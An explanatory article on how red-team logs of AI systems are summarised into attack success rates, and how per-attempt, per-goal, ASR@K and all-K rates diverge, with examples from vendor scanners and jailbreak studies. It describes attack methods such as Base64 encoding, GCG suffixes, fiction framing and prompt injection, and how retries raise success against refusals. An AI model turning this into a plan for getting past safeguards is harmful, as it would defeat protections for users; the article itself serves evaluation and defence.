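# Summarising AI red-team sessions: which numbers inform and which mislead

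## What a red-team session records and how reports summarise it

AI red teaming means deliberately attacking an AI system to find out what makes it misbehave. The name comes from computer security, where a red team plays an intruder and looks for weaknesses in an organisation's defences. With generative AI, the tester usually plays a hostile user. Microsoft describes the work as simulating someone who tries to make the system misbehave in a particular way. It covers content failures, such as hateful text or advice on self-harm, and security failures, such as leaked personal data or an action the operator had forbidden.

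A benchmark puts the same fixed questions to every system. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a red team can adapt its attacks to the system it is testing and search for the worst behaviour it can find. Automated tools have narrowed that difference. With these tools, one language model writes or rewrites the attacks, the system under test answers them, and another model decides which answers count as failures. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) observes that such methods blur the line between red teaming and benchmarking.

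An automated exercise can produce thousands of conversations. Few people who have to act on the results will read them all, so testers summarise them in a few numbers: how many attempts they made, how many succeeded, and how many fell into each category of harm or used each method.

### Showing that a failure can happen, and measuring how often it does

Suppose a tester gets a chatbot to write a convincing phishing email once, after ninety-nine refusals. That one success shows that the chatbot can do it, even though it refused every other time and the tester picked the request because it looked promising. Chouldechova and colleagues call this kind of red teaming an "existence proof", and they value it for finding failures that nobody had thought to look for. Such a proof requires a response that is actually harmful and, ideally, a record good enough for someone else to reproduce the result.

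The same hundred conversations also give an attack success rate (ASR) of 1%. ASR is the share of attempts, or of the things attempted, that count as successful. Testers cite it to claim that one system is safer than another, that a fix worked, or that a new attack beats older ones. These claims depend on the ninety-nine refusals as well as the one success, and on the choice of requests, the number of tries and the standard for success. Chouldechova and colleagues examined well-cited studies of jailbreaking (getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse) and argue that comparisons of ASRs often fail on these points. They also found that papers often define ASR ambiguously and that the field has no standard names for its variants.

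Even a carefully measured attack success rate (ASR) applies only to attacks, not to ordinary use. Microsoft lists this as a limit of its own tool, whose runs contain only adversarial inputs. An ASR of 8% therefore does not mean that 8% of customers will see something harmful. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the outcome can also change significantly with the red team's make-up and instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools.

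Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, finds that whether a failure is stronger evidence than a clean result depends on how common the failure is. Kaur derives the largest factor by which a single result can shift belief when the testing budget is fixed. If the failure would occur more often than a calculable rate, a modest benchmark with no failures is stronger evidence than one reproduced failure. Below that rate, no benchmark of feasible size gives the required evidence of safety, at least when the trials are roughly independent and the scoring rule stays the same. This threshold is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of tests, so doubling the tests halves it.

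### One entry in the log

Both uses start with a log of attempts. Microsoft's *Run AI Red Teaming Agent locally (preview)*, a guide to the company's automated scanner, includes a sample entry. The table shows this entry beside the terms it illustrates.

| Term | Meaning | In Microsoft's sample entry |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | One thing the attacker tries to make the system do | No field of its own; a reader has to infer it from the message |
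| Attack method | A repeatable way of making attempts, applied to many goals | Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits |
| Attempt | One complete try at a goal, which may take one message or a whole conversation | The entry as a whole |
| Turn | One message from the attacker and the system's reply to it | One |
| Response | What the system returned | A short apology, also in Base64 |
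| Verdict | The decision whether the attempt succeeded | Not successful |
| Severity | How harmful the response is, on a scale | "Very low" |

The entry also records a risk category (violence), a level of attack complexity (easy) and a reason for the verdict: "Refusal message detected in system response." The decoded request is for what a file of meeting notes contains about rape, and the model replies that it cannot open the file. The verdict stands because the model produced nothing harmful. But the model had no file to open, so the entry is poor evidence that it would have withheld the contents if it had one. The entry still counts as much as any other refusal in the success rate.

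The judge decides whether a response counts as a success, and may be a person, a simple rule or another model. Judges sometimes count harmless responses as successes. The share of harmless responses misjudged this way is the judge's false positive rate, and Microsoft recommends that users review the results for such errors before acting on them.

Without a field for the goal, a reader may be unable to tell which entries are attempts at the same goal, and so can't count the goals the attacker reached. The tool in *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) records the original request with the transformed one, the response and the verdict, which makes entries easy to group. A log should also mark attempts that ended in an error, because the per-attempt rate is the number of successful attempts divided by the number of valid ones. In Palo Alto Networks' *AI Red Teaming using Attack Library Report*, the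 documentation of a commercial scanner, the attack success rate (ASR) likewise covers only attacks that yielded a valid response.

A session is a bounded series of attempts by one red-team tester or tool. The budget is the limit on the attempts, turns, time or money the attacker may use to pursue a goal. A distinct weakness is a single underlying fault. Many successful attempts can exploit the same fault, so the number of successes can exceed the number of distinct weaknesses.

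### What Microsoft's scorecard and Dreadnode's dashboard print

Microsoft's scanner condenses its log into a scorecard. At the top stands an overall ASR, followed by the ASR for each risk category, for each level of attack complexity, for the two in combination, and for every single method within a category. The default categories are violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. Complexity refers to the effort that an attack demands of the attacker:

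- baseline: the plain request, with no attack method applied
- easy: little effort, such as re-encoding the text
- moderate: access to a resource such as another generative model
- difficult: considerable resources; the default example combines two methods

Microsoft explains that a scan by default sends ten plain requests in each of the four categories, 40 in all. If the user adds the default groups of attack methods, the scanner sends each request unchanged and in three easy versions, one moderate version and one difficult version, which makes 240 attempts. Half of these use easy methods, so those methods have the most influence on the overall ASR. A single cell in the finest breakdown contains only ten attempts. Counts beside the percentages show how small such samples are, as in a scan on Microsoft's community site that gives 5/16 under a self-harm rate of 31.25%.

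Microsoft's launch announcement, *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent* (2025), describes a scanner aimed at attacks that succeed in a single turn. Microsoft's *Run AI Red Teaming Agent in the cloud* covers attacks of several turns (five in the sample code), tests of AI agents, and scans that repeat on a schedule after deployment. One attempt in a newer scorecard may therefore be a whole conversation.

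Dreadnode, an American company with its own red-teaming platform, offers a wider set of charts. Its *Analytics & Reporting* lists the ASR by attack method, by category of harm, by transform, and by each pairing of method and transform. A transform rewrites the request, for example by translating it or framing it as role-play, and testers can combine it with any attack method. Other charts show the total number of trials for each method and the average number per goal. In the company's example, one method used 254 trials and two others about 94 and 86, or roughly 25, 9 and 9 trials per goal with ten goals per method. Dreadnode interprets a low average as a bad sign for the defender. The dashboard also shows a best-attack rate for each pairing of attacker model and judge model, which is the success rate of the highest-scoring attack method.

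Dreadnode's "trial" corresponds only loosely to an attempt. In its page on analytics the company defines a trial as an individual exchange of prompt and response, which is a turn, while in Dreadnode's *Assessments* a trial can be either one exchange or one conversation. The ASR has two definitions as well:

- In Dreadnode's *Overview Dashboard*, it is the number of attack runs with a finding of at least low severity, divided by all attack runs. A run is one execution of an attack method, typically against one goal, and may contain many trials.
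- In Dreadnode's page on assessments, it is the fraction of trials that achieved the goal.

An attack success rate (ASR) can differ greatly depending on whether it counts variants or trials. Dreadnode's *Run your first AI red-teaming campaign* reports a headline ASR of 80% against Meta's Llama 4 Scout. The campaign had a single goal, which the tool tried in five variants. Four succeeded, in 1, 1, 2 and 1 trials, and the fifth failed in all 70 of its trials. A count by trial would therefore give four or five successes in 75, or between 5% and 7%. Dreadnode advises readers to treat the 70 failures as inconclusive, because the model may have been unable to decode the request.

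Severity can also change the headline ASR. The platform's judge scores each response from 0 to 1, and the dashboard's ASR counts every score of 0.3 or higher. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) reports a larger test of Llama 4 Scout with 68 goals, 674 attack runs and 7,727 trials. It gives an ASR of 85% (573 of the 674 runs), and also sorts the same runs into 401 jailbreaks, 20 partial successes and 253 refusals. Jailbreaks and partial successes add up to only 421, so at least 152 of the 573 successes must also be classed as refusals. The number of low-severity findings is exactly 152. Without them the ASR is 62.5%, and full jailbreaks alone give 59.5%.

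Some reports include counts of attack goals alongside the attack success rate (ASR). Palo Alto Networks' *AI Red Teaming using Agent Report* gives the total number of attack goals, the number achieved, the ASR and an overall risk score for the system.

### An invented exercise with four correct success rates

The following exercise is invented, with round numbers that make the arithmetic easy to check. A team tests a chatbot on 40 goals, ten in each of four categories of harm. The team uses three attack methods, A, B and C, and makes five attempts with each method at every goal. That gives 600 attempts, all valid. The attempts average four turns each, so the log holds 2,400 turns.

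| Method | Attempts | Successful attempts | Goals reached at least once, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 200 | 12 | 6 |
| C | 200 | 30 | 9 |
| All three | 600 | 48 | 14 |

The last column adds up to 19 because it counts some goals under more than one method. The team reached 14 different goals: seven of the ten in category 1, four in category 2, two in category 3 and one in category 4.

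From this one log the team can print four figures, each under the name "attack success rate".

| Rate | Calculation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 48 / 600 | Share of all attempts that succeeded |
| 15% | 30 / 200 | Share of method C's attempts that succeeded |
| 22.5% | 9 / 40 | Share of goals that method C reached at least once in five attempts |
| 35% | 14 / 40 | Share of goals that any method reached at least once in fifteen attempts |

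These figures are all correct, but they differ in whether they count attempts or goals and in which methods they include. Rates by goal are often written as ASR@K, the share of goals reached at least once within K attempts. In this notation, the 22.5% is method C's ASR@5, and the 35% is an ASR@15 for the three methods together.

A summary of the chatbot's defences might lead with 8%, and a paper that introduces method C might lead with 22.5%. A reader who saw 8% and 35% in separate documents, each labelled only ASR, would naturally infer that one chatbot is over four times as vulnerable as the other, when both numbers come from the same chatbot and the same 600 attempts. Adding the method's name to the label would not always help. Method B reached 6 of the 40 goals (15%), and method C succeeded in 15% of its attempts. The two methods would look equally strong in a chart of these figures,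 although C had two and a half times as many successes as B from the same number of attempts.

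## What the attack success rate divides by what

One log of 600 attempts gave four correct percentages because the term "attack success rate" doesn't specify what to count or what to divide by. Published definitions also differ. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* divides the number of successful attacks by the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the rates in jailbreaking papers as shares of goals, and they call the word "attack" misleading because it suggests a share of attacks.

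### Four rates from one set of attempts

A tester pursues *n* goals. For each goal, the tester makes *a* valid attempts, of which *s* succeed, and both *a* and *s* may vary between goals. Four rates can be calculated from a log of these attempts.

| Rate | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Per-attempt rate | sum of s over all goals / sum of a over all goals | What share of the recorded attempts succeeded? |
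| Average of per-goal rates | mean of s / a over the n goals | How likely is one attempt to succeed at a goal drawn at random from the list? |
| ASR@K | goals with at least one success in K attempts / n | What share of the goals can an attacker reach with K tries at each? |
| All-K rate | goals with K successes in K attempts / n | On what share of the goals does the attack work every time? |

The best-attack rate can be any one of these, taken for the highest-scoring method alone.

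Tools use different names for these rates. *Reporting*, part of the manual for the open-source scanner garak, treats each prompt as a goal and calls the per-attempt rate "pooled ASR", the average of per-goal rates "hit@1" and ASR@K "hit@k". *τ-bench* (2024) introduced the all-K rate as "pass^k" for testing AI agents on work such as customer service, where an agent has to get the task right every time.

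The garak manual has a sample result for five prompts. With five replies to each, the figures mean that each prompt produced exactly one successful attack. The pooled rate is 5/25, or 20%, and hit@1 is also 20%, but hit@5 is 100%. The all-K rate for K = 5, which garak does not print, would be zero. According to the manual, the pooled rate understates the risk, since an attacker can keep retrying and needs only one success. This is true if the attacker can retry freely and recognise a success. If the operator suspends an account after one suspicious request, hit@1 is closer to the attacker's chance of success.

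A low all-K rate should give a defender little reassurance, for the same reason. The rate is more useful to a tester who wants to rerun an attack after every change to the system, because an attack that works one time in five is a poor test of whether a fix still works.

In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) consulted a judge k times on each jailbreak prompt and counted the prompt as successful only if all k verdicts were "harmful". The resulting success rate looks like an all-K rate, and it fell by 12 to 24 percentage points across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge as k rose from 1 to 10. The judge was a language model with some randomness in its answers, and when they removed that randomness, the fall disappeared. The drop therefore measures the judge's inconsistency, not the share of attacks that would fail on a second try.

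A log with five attempts per goal also gives estimates for smaller values of K. If s of a goal's a attempts succeeded, the share of possible K-attempt selections with no success is (a − s choose K) / (a choose K), where "a choose K" is the number of ways to pick K items out of a. The goal contributes one minus that share to ASR@K and (s choose K) / (a choose K) to the all-K rate.

Method C in the invented exercise had 30 successes in 200 attempts and reached 9 of its 40 goals. Suppose it reached four of those goals on all five attempts and the other five on two attempts each. For K = 2, a goal with two successes in five attempts has ten possible pairs of attempts. Seven of the pairs contain at least one success and one contains two, so the goal adds 0.7 to the ASR@2 count and 0.1 to the all-2 count.

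| Method C | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR@K | 15% | 18.75% | 22.5% |
| All-K rate | 15% | 11.25% | 10% |

At K = 1, both equal the average of the per-goal rates. They diverge as K grows, so if a report gives only one of them and leaves out K, readers can't interpret the number.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) states that, for agent tests, the counting formula requires the attempts to be interchangeable, which holds when earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. Attempts are not interchangeable if an attacker rewrites each message in response to the last refusal, or if an attempt plants something in an agent's memory. In those cases only the actual order of the attempts is informative, so the tester should report the share of goals reached within the first K attempts.

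### Unequal attempts and stopping at the first success

The per-attempt rate equals the average of the per-goal rates when every goal gets the same number of attempts. Otherwise, the per-attempt rate weights each goal by its number of attempts, while the average weights all goals equally.

Testers tend to spend more effort where they see a chance of success. Suppose the team makes ten attempts instead of five at each of the nine goals that method C can reach, and those attempts succeed at the same rate as before. The log now has 60 successes in 245 attempts, so the per-attempt rate rises from 15% to 24.5% even though the chatbot hasn't changed. The average of the per-goal rates stays at 15%.

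Stopping at the first success, by contrast, lowers the per-attempt rate. Many attack tools do this to save time, so easy goals use few attempts while hard ones use the full allowance. Suppose method C stops as soon as it reaches a goal, with a limit of five attempts per goal. The four easiest goals take one attempt each, the other five reachable goals take three each, and the 31 goals it never reaches take all five. ASR@5 is still 22.5%, but the per-attempt rate falls from 15% in the full log to 5.2% (9 successes in 174 attempts).

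The same thing happened in Dreadnode's small campaign against Llama 4 Scout. The success rate per trial was 5% to 7% because the one variant that failed used most of the trials, but averaging the five variants' own success rates would give at least 70%.

The average of the per-goal rates is also biased when a tool stops early. Take a goal at which each attempt has a 40% chance of success, again with a limit of five. Four times in ten the first attempt succeeds and the log shows 1 out of 1, or 100%. If the second attempt is the first to succeed, the log shows 50%. Averaged over all the possible outcomes, the recorded rate is 60%, one and a half times the true chance. The per-attempt rate recovers the 40% if many goals are all equally hard, but if they differ, it gives more weight to the hard ones. The share of goals reached on the first attempt avoids both biases, though it ignores the rest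 of the data.

Early stopping distorts ASR@K less, provided the tester counts a goal as reached however early the tool stopped. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) defines the rate as the share of goals with at least one success, where each goal has its own number of attempts, up to K. A script can still get the rate wrong by dropping every goal with fewer than K attempts, because under early stopping those are mostly the goals the attacker reached. garak leaves out prompts with fewer than k usable replies when it estimates hit@k. Where prompts received different numbers of replies, it also prints a separate figure that covers all the prompts, using however many replies each one received.

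### What a success rate is an estimate of

These formulas describe what happened in one log. Readers usually want to know whether one system would resist attack better than another, or whether a new method is stronger in general. Chouldechova and colleagues compare drawing such conclusions to interpreting a clinical trial. If 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years and 40% on the standard one, concluding that the new treatment is better means generalising from the patients in the study to patients outside it. That conclusion also depends on measuring the same thing in both groups. Comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on the other would be invalid, however many patients took part.

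In their account, an attack success rate likewise estimates an underlying probability, and a tester has to fix four things before that probability has a definite value.

- The success criterion settles which responses count as undesirable behaviour.
- The goal distribution is the population of harmful requests that the tested ones stand for.
- The conditions cover what the attacker knows, may change and may spend, including whether the attacker tunes the attack on the target itself or on another model.
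- The aggregation rule turns the results of single attempts into a result for each goal and then into one rate.

The criterion, the goal distribution and the conditions make up what they call a probabilistic threat model, a term taken from the security practice of writing down what an attacker can do before testing a defence. The four rates in the table above differ only in aggregation.

Two rates are then comparable if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing, which the paper calls conceptual coherence, and each rate is a valid measurement of its own probability. A confidence interval doesn't help establish either condition. It deals with chance variation in the sample, so it can be narrow even when the rate measures the wrong quantity.

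Adding a label to the rate doesn't help much either. "Top-1", for example, has at least two meanings in the papers that Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed. It can mean the share of goals on which at least one attack variant succeeds, or the highest success rate of any single variant across all goals. In the invented exercise, which used three methods, the first definition gives 35% and the second gives 22.5%.

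A large comparison of jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues (2024) reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for requests about political activities, which OpenAI's rules restricted. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests against the rules that probably applied at the time, and judged one clearly prohibited, seven borderline and two clearly allowed. Several only asked whether the model *could* produce campaign material, and in one such case Llama 3 replied that it could and asked for details. The 80% may be calculated correctly, but the ten requests do not represent the forbidden behaviour that the rate is meant to measure. The judge can cause a similar failure by applying a different standard from the one the tester wrote down.

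A team that reruns an identical scan on the same product every week already holds most of the four elements constant, so requiring a full threat model may seem excessive. The team still needs to check that the judge is equally accurate on the old and new versions. Problems arise mainly when someone compares rates from different documents.

### The comparison of 0.89 with 0.31

Their main example is a comparison within a single paper. Huang and colleagues (2023) proposed an attack, Generation Exploitation, that leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the model's text-generation settings, such as how randomly it chooses each word. They compared it on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an established attack that searches for a string of characters to append to the request. They reported success rates of 0.89 for their method and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded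 that theirs was more effective.

Chouldechova and colleagues reconstructed how each number came about. For GCG, the search ran for 500 steps on each request. The researchers then took the final string, generated one response, and had the judge rate it. For Generation Exploitation, they used 49 settings and drew eight responses under each, which makes 392 responses per request. A scoring model picked the most promising of the 392, and the judge rated that one. The 0.31 is therefore a one-response rate, and the 0.89 is close to an ASR@392. (It is only close, because the scoring model can overlook a success. When Chouldechova and colleagues let the judge itself choose, the rate rose only modestly.)

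If each response to a request has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that all 392 responses fail is 0.99^392, or about 0.02. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 0.98. The same weakness would appear as a 1% success rate under the rule applied to GCG and as 98% under the rule applied to Generation Exploitation.

The published numbers are not enough to tell which attack is better, or whether the two are equal. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test. GCG produces a string at each of its 500 steps, so one could take 392 of those strings, generate a response with each, and count the attack as successful on a request if any of the responses succeeds.

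They also tested how much the settings contribute. Using 100 harmful requests from the original study and the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat, they drew 49 responses per request under each of the 49 settings. The success rate for a single response stayed at about 20% under nearly all the settings, except those with the highest levels of randomness. The large gains appeared when they counted a request as a success if any of its 49 responses succeeded. Much of the apparent effect of changing the settings therefore came from combining randomness with many tries.

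The 20% figure also shows the risk of converting one kind of rate into another. *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers*, an article by the red-teaming software company Promptfoo, gives a formula for estimating the single-attempt rate from ASR@K: 1 − (1 − ASR)^(1/K). With an ASR of 0.89 and a K of 392, it gives about 0.6% per response, far below the roughly 20% in the rerun. As Promptfoo notes, the formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. But some real requests succeed on many tries and others almost never do, so the average single-attempt rate can't be recovered from one ASR@K figure.

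Nguyen and colleagues found that the ranking of two attack methods reversed when they changed the number of attempts allowed per request. They tested both methods on Vicuna-7B, an open model, with 50 harmful requests. DeepInception wraps the request in fiction, while the rewording method repeatedly rephrases it. In the first set-up, DeepInception had one response per request, and the rewording method had five separate searches of up to five rounds each. In the second, each method had at most five candidate responses per request.

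| Method | Original allowance | Success rate | Changed allowance | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 1 response | 32% | 5 responses | 66% |
| Rewriting | 5 searches of up to 5 rounds | 64% | 1 search of up to 5 rounds | 16% |

The judge and the requests were the same throughout. Rewriting lost starting points as well as attempts, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. Nguyen and colleagues also did not repeat the runs to measure how much the rates vary by chance. The second comparison equalises only the number of candidates, since rewriting makes extra calls to the model to reword requests and check for refusals. Still, a 32-point lead for one method became a 50-point lead for the other, and a table of only method names and rates would not have shown why.

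### Failed requests, blocked inputs and unclear verdicts

The denominator can also be wrong for a more ordinary reason, which is that it counts prompts that never reached the model. Karuppiah (2025), in *Validity of Scan Reports Despite Logged Errors*, asked on Microsoft's support forum whether to trust a red-team report whose log contained errors. The report gave an attack success rate of zero for every test, which looked like a perfect result. A Microsoft moderator found that requests in all risk categories had ended in a "404" error, which a server returns when it cannot find the address. The prompts had never reached the model, and the evaluation had scored empty or failed conversations, so the moderator advised treating the report as invalid.

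Palo Alto Networks follows the opposite rule and leaves errors out of the calculation. Under that rule, Karuppiah's scan has no success rate, because it had zero valid attempts and dividing by zero is undefined. Software should show this as a blank, as garak does in its breakdown by type of request, where the score is "null" if no reply was usable.

Strands Agents' *Reading the report*, a guide to a toolkit for testing AI agents, has a sample summary line that other reports could copy: "3 of 5 attacks breached (60.0%, 1 errored excluded)". The line gives the count, the rate and the exclusion, so a reader can work out that the rate would have been 50% if the error had counted as a failed attack. However, the toolkit always sets a result's "passed" field to true when the attack ends in an error. A script that counts passes instead of reading the field for the result's state would therefore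 give the same false reassurance as Karuppiah's report.

Counting errors as failures is sometimes reasonable. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on business tasks, treats system errors as unsuccessful trials, which is cautious because failures lower the agent's score. In a red-team exercise, the same rule lowers the attack success rate and can make the target look safer than it is.

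Leaving errors out can also mislead, because errors may be spread unevenly across categories. Suppose 30 of the 48 successes in the invented exercise came from the 150 attempts in category 1. If the connection dropped during 100 of those attempts at random, about 10 successes in 50 valid attempts would remain. The category's rate would still be 20%, but the overall rate would fall from 8% to 5.6% (28 out of 500), because the category with the highest success rate would have less weight. A count of errors for each category and method would let readers see this imbalance.

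Some errors occur because the language model that writes the attacks refuses to do so. Strands Agents records such an attack as an error, unless the messages already sent had produced a breach, in which case it counts as a success. Each rule is sound on its own, since a breach should count and an unfinished attack proves little. But interrupted attacks then enter the success rate only when they succeed, which pushes the rate up.

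How to count a blocked input depends on what is being tested. Many products have a filter that may reject a message before the model sees it. If the filter also protects real users, the block is a successful defence and should count in the denominator as a failed attack. If the filter exists only in the test environment, or belongs to a service that the finished product will not use, the attempt provides no information about the product and should be left out of the denominator. If a filter had stopped 200 of the 600 attempts in the invented exercise, with the 48 successes among the rest, the success rate would be 8% for the complete system and 12% (48 out of 400) for the model behind the filter. A tool that records the filter's rejections as technical errors, and so excludes them, would wrongly report 12% for the complete system.

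Unclear verdicts are harder to classify, since the attack did run and may have succeeded. Microsoft's *Results and Reporting*, which documents the company's RAMPART testing framework, distinguishes four outcomes: safe, unsafe, undetermined and error. Its attack success rate is the number of unsafe results divided by all results other than errors, so undetermined results count, in effect, as failed attacks. Its safety pass rate divides safe results by the same total. If the two rates add up to less than 100%, the remainder is the share of undetermined results. DefectDojo, a platform that collects security findings, imports undetermined results from another Microsoft tool, PyRIT, as low-severity findings for a person to read.

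Suppose 60 of the 600 attempts were undetermined, in addition to the 48 clear successes. The rate would be 8% if the undetermined attempts were counted as failures, 8.9% if they were left out, and 18% if they all turned out to be successes. Reporting the range from 8% to 18% is more honest than choosing a convention without saying so, and reading the 60 conversations would narrow it.

Partial compliance raises a related problem in the numerator. By default, Strands Agents counts a score of 0.3 or higher out of 1 as a breach, and an agent scores 0.3 if it engages with the request or leaks part of the answer. The documentation calls this default deliberately conservative and suggests a threshold of 0.7 to count only substantial compromise. In the guide's example of six attacks, four count as breaches at 0.3 and three at 0.7, so the success rate is 67% or 50%.

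When an attack takes several turns, the unit being counted needs care. Palo Alto Networks counts each multi-turn attack once, on its final attempt, because the judge can rate the exchange only when it is over. In the Strands Agents example, one attack kept four turns, discarded two others in which the target had refused, and then succeeded. It counts as one success in one attempt, and the two refusals appear only in a separate column headed "blocked", which a hurried reader could easily mistake for a count of failed attacks.

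## How the success rate grows with repeated attempts

An attacker can usually try again after a refusal, so ASR@K, the share of goals reached within K attempts, stays level or rises as K grows. How fast it rises depends on how the chance of success varies from goal to goal, which a per-attempt rate does not show.

### One goal, and many goals of unequal difficulty

If each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, regardless of earlier attempts, then one attempt fails with probability 1 − p and K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^K. As Nguyen and colleagues illustrate, when p is 1%, 90 attempts give the attacker about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once.

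This formula can overestimate the share of goals reached if it uses a report's overall per-attempt rate. In the invented exercise, that rate was 8% and every goal received 15 attempts. The formula gives 1 − 0.92^15, or 71% of the goals, but the team reached 35%.

The formula applies to a single goal, and 40 goals with an average chance of 8% behave differently from 40 goals with a chance of 8% each. Suppose half the goals have a 16% chance of success per attempt and the other half have none, so the average is still 8%. Fifteen attempts at each goal would succeed at least once on about 93% of the first half and none of the second, or about 46% of all goals. Repeated successes at an easy goal raise the per-attempt rate, but ASR@15 counts that goal only once.

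If attempts are independent and every goal gets the same number, the per-attempt rate determines only a range for the expected ASR@K. The lower limit is the per-attempt rate itself, reached when some goals succeed on every attempt and the rest never do. The upper limit is the formula's prediction, reached when all goals are equally hard. For the invented exercise, the range is 8% to 71%.

A published result shows how far off the prediction can be. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security company Gray Swan measured how often strong prompt injections got past Anthropic's model. A prompt injection hides instructions in material an AI system reads, such as a web page.

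| Attempts | Reported success rate | Prediction if every case had a 4.7% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

At ten attempts, the prediction is less than five percentage points too high, so a tester who checked the formula there might well have trusted it at 100 attempts.

### Estimating ASR@K from logged attempts

If the log contains several attempts at each goal, there is no need to assume that the goals are equally difficult. The counting formula introduced earlier, 1 − (a − s choose K) / (a choose K), estimates the chance of at least one success in K attempts at a goal, based on its a logged attempts and s successes. ASR@K is the average of these estimates over the goals.

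Suppose a tester achieved one goal in 2 of 100 attempts and wants the chance of achieving it at least once in ten. The counting formula takes every possible selection of ten logged attempts and finds the share that contains neither success. That share is (98 choose 10) / (100 choose 10), which simplifies to (90 × 89) / (100 × 99), or 80.9%. The estimate for this goal is therefore 19.1%, which is then averaged with the estimates for the other goals. Putting the observed 2% into the shortcut 1 − (1 − p)^K gives a similar 18.3%. For K = 50, however, the counting formula gives 75% and the shortcut 64%. Over many possible logs, the counting formula is right on average, while the shortcut is too low.

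The formula comes from research on code-writing models by Chen and colleagues (2021). *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that it works only if the log has at least K attempts per goal. A tester with 100 attempts per goal can't use it to estimate an attacker's success rate with 1,000.

### Extrapolating with SABER

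Feng and colleagues propose a method called SABER for this purpose. It replaces the single p with a distribution of probabilities, in which each goal has its own probability.

1. The tester attacks every goal n times, for example 100 times, and records the number of successes.
2. The model treats each goal as having its own fixed chance of success, and assumes that these chances follow a Beta distribution. This is a family of curves over the range from 0 to 1, whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. The average chance is α / (α + β). A small α means that many goals have a chance close to zero.
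3. Software finds the α and β that make the recorded successes most probable. A goal with no success in 100 attempts counts as evidence of a low chance, which may still be above zero.
4. The fitted curve gives ASR@K for any K. A randomly drawn goal withstands the first attempt with probability β / (α + β). If it does, it withstands the second with probability (β + 1) / (α + β + 1), and so on. Multiplying K such terms gives the share of goals still unreached.

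For example, Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in a simulation. With these values, about 30% of goals have a chance of success below 1% per attempt, and about 15% have a chance above 20%.

| Attempts per goal | ASR@K with α = 0.4, β = 4 | ASR@K if all goals had the average chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 89% | practically 100% |

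Attackers achieve the easy goals early, so the remaining goals are increasingly hard. The first attempt at a goal has a 9% chance of success, but the hundredth has a chance of about 0.4% if the previous 99 failed.

When the number of attempts K is large, the share of unreached goals shrinks roughly in proportion to K^(−α). The version of SABER that usually performed best uses this rule to extrapolate from the ASR measured at n attempts. If α = 0.4, making ten times as many attempts leaves 0.1^0.4, or about 40%, of the remaining goals unreached. For example, if 26% were unreached after 100 attempts, about 10% should be unreached after 1,000.

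To test SABER, the researchers took 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. They combined three attack methods, two target models and two judges, and sampled each request 10,000 times in each of the 12 combinations. They calculated the true ASR@1000 from these samples, then tried to predict it from 100 attempts per request. The abstract gives SABER's average error as 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a simpler method. The introduction gives 1.25 instead, but the 12 errors in the results table average 1.66.

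The simpler method estimates the chance of reaching a goal within K attempts by putting the goal's observed success rate, p, into 1 − (1 − p)^K. If a goal has no successes in 100 attempts, this estimate is zero for any K, yet many such goals are reached between the 100th and 1,000th attempts.

SABER's largest error was about six percentage points, when it predicted 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%. Feng and colleagues report that it underestimates more often than it overestimates, which makes the target look safer than it is. The Beta curve also passed their test of fit in only nine of the 12 combinations. One reason they give for the other three is an unusually large number of goals on which attacks almost always or almost never succeed. The targets were Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini, so SABER may not be as accurate on a current model with much lower success rates.

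The experiment also showed why ranking attacks by their success on one attempt can mislead. Against GPT-4.1 mini, a model trained to write suffixes for harmful requests did better on a single attempt than random changes to spelling and capital letters. By 15 attempts the random changes were ahead, and at 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the suffix model. The fitted α was 0.37 for the random changes and 0.16 for the suffix model. The suffix model succeeded easily on many requests and almost never on many others, so extra attempts helped it less.

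### Goals that never fall, and attempts spread over many goals

Under a Beta distribution, every goal is eventually achieved. A real system may have a filter that always stops certain requests, and then ASR@K levels off below 100%. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a fraction π of the goals can never be achieved, so the curve levels off at 1 − π. Estimating π from a short log is difficult. In the invented exercise, all 15 attempts failed for 26 goals, and the log doesn't show which of these would be achieved on the sixteenth attempt and which would still not be achieved after 1,500.

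A tester who can write more goals often learns more from them than from extra attempts at the same goals. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts in total, the researchers estimated α most precisely with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 goals. A tester with a short, fixed list of goals has to use any extra attempts on repeats.

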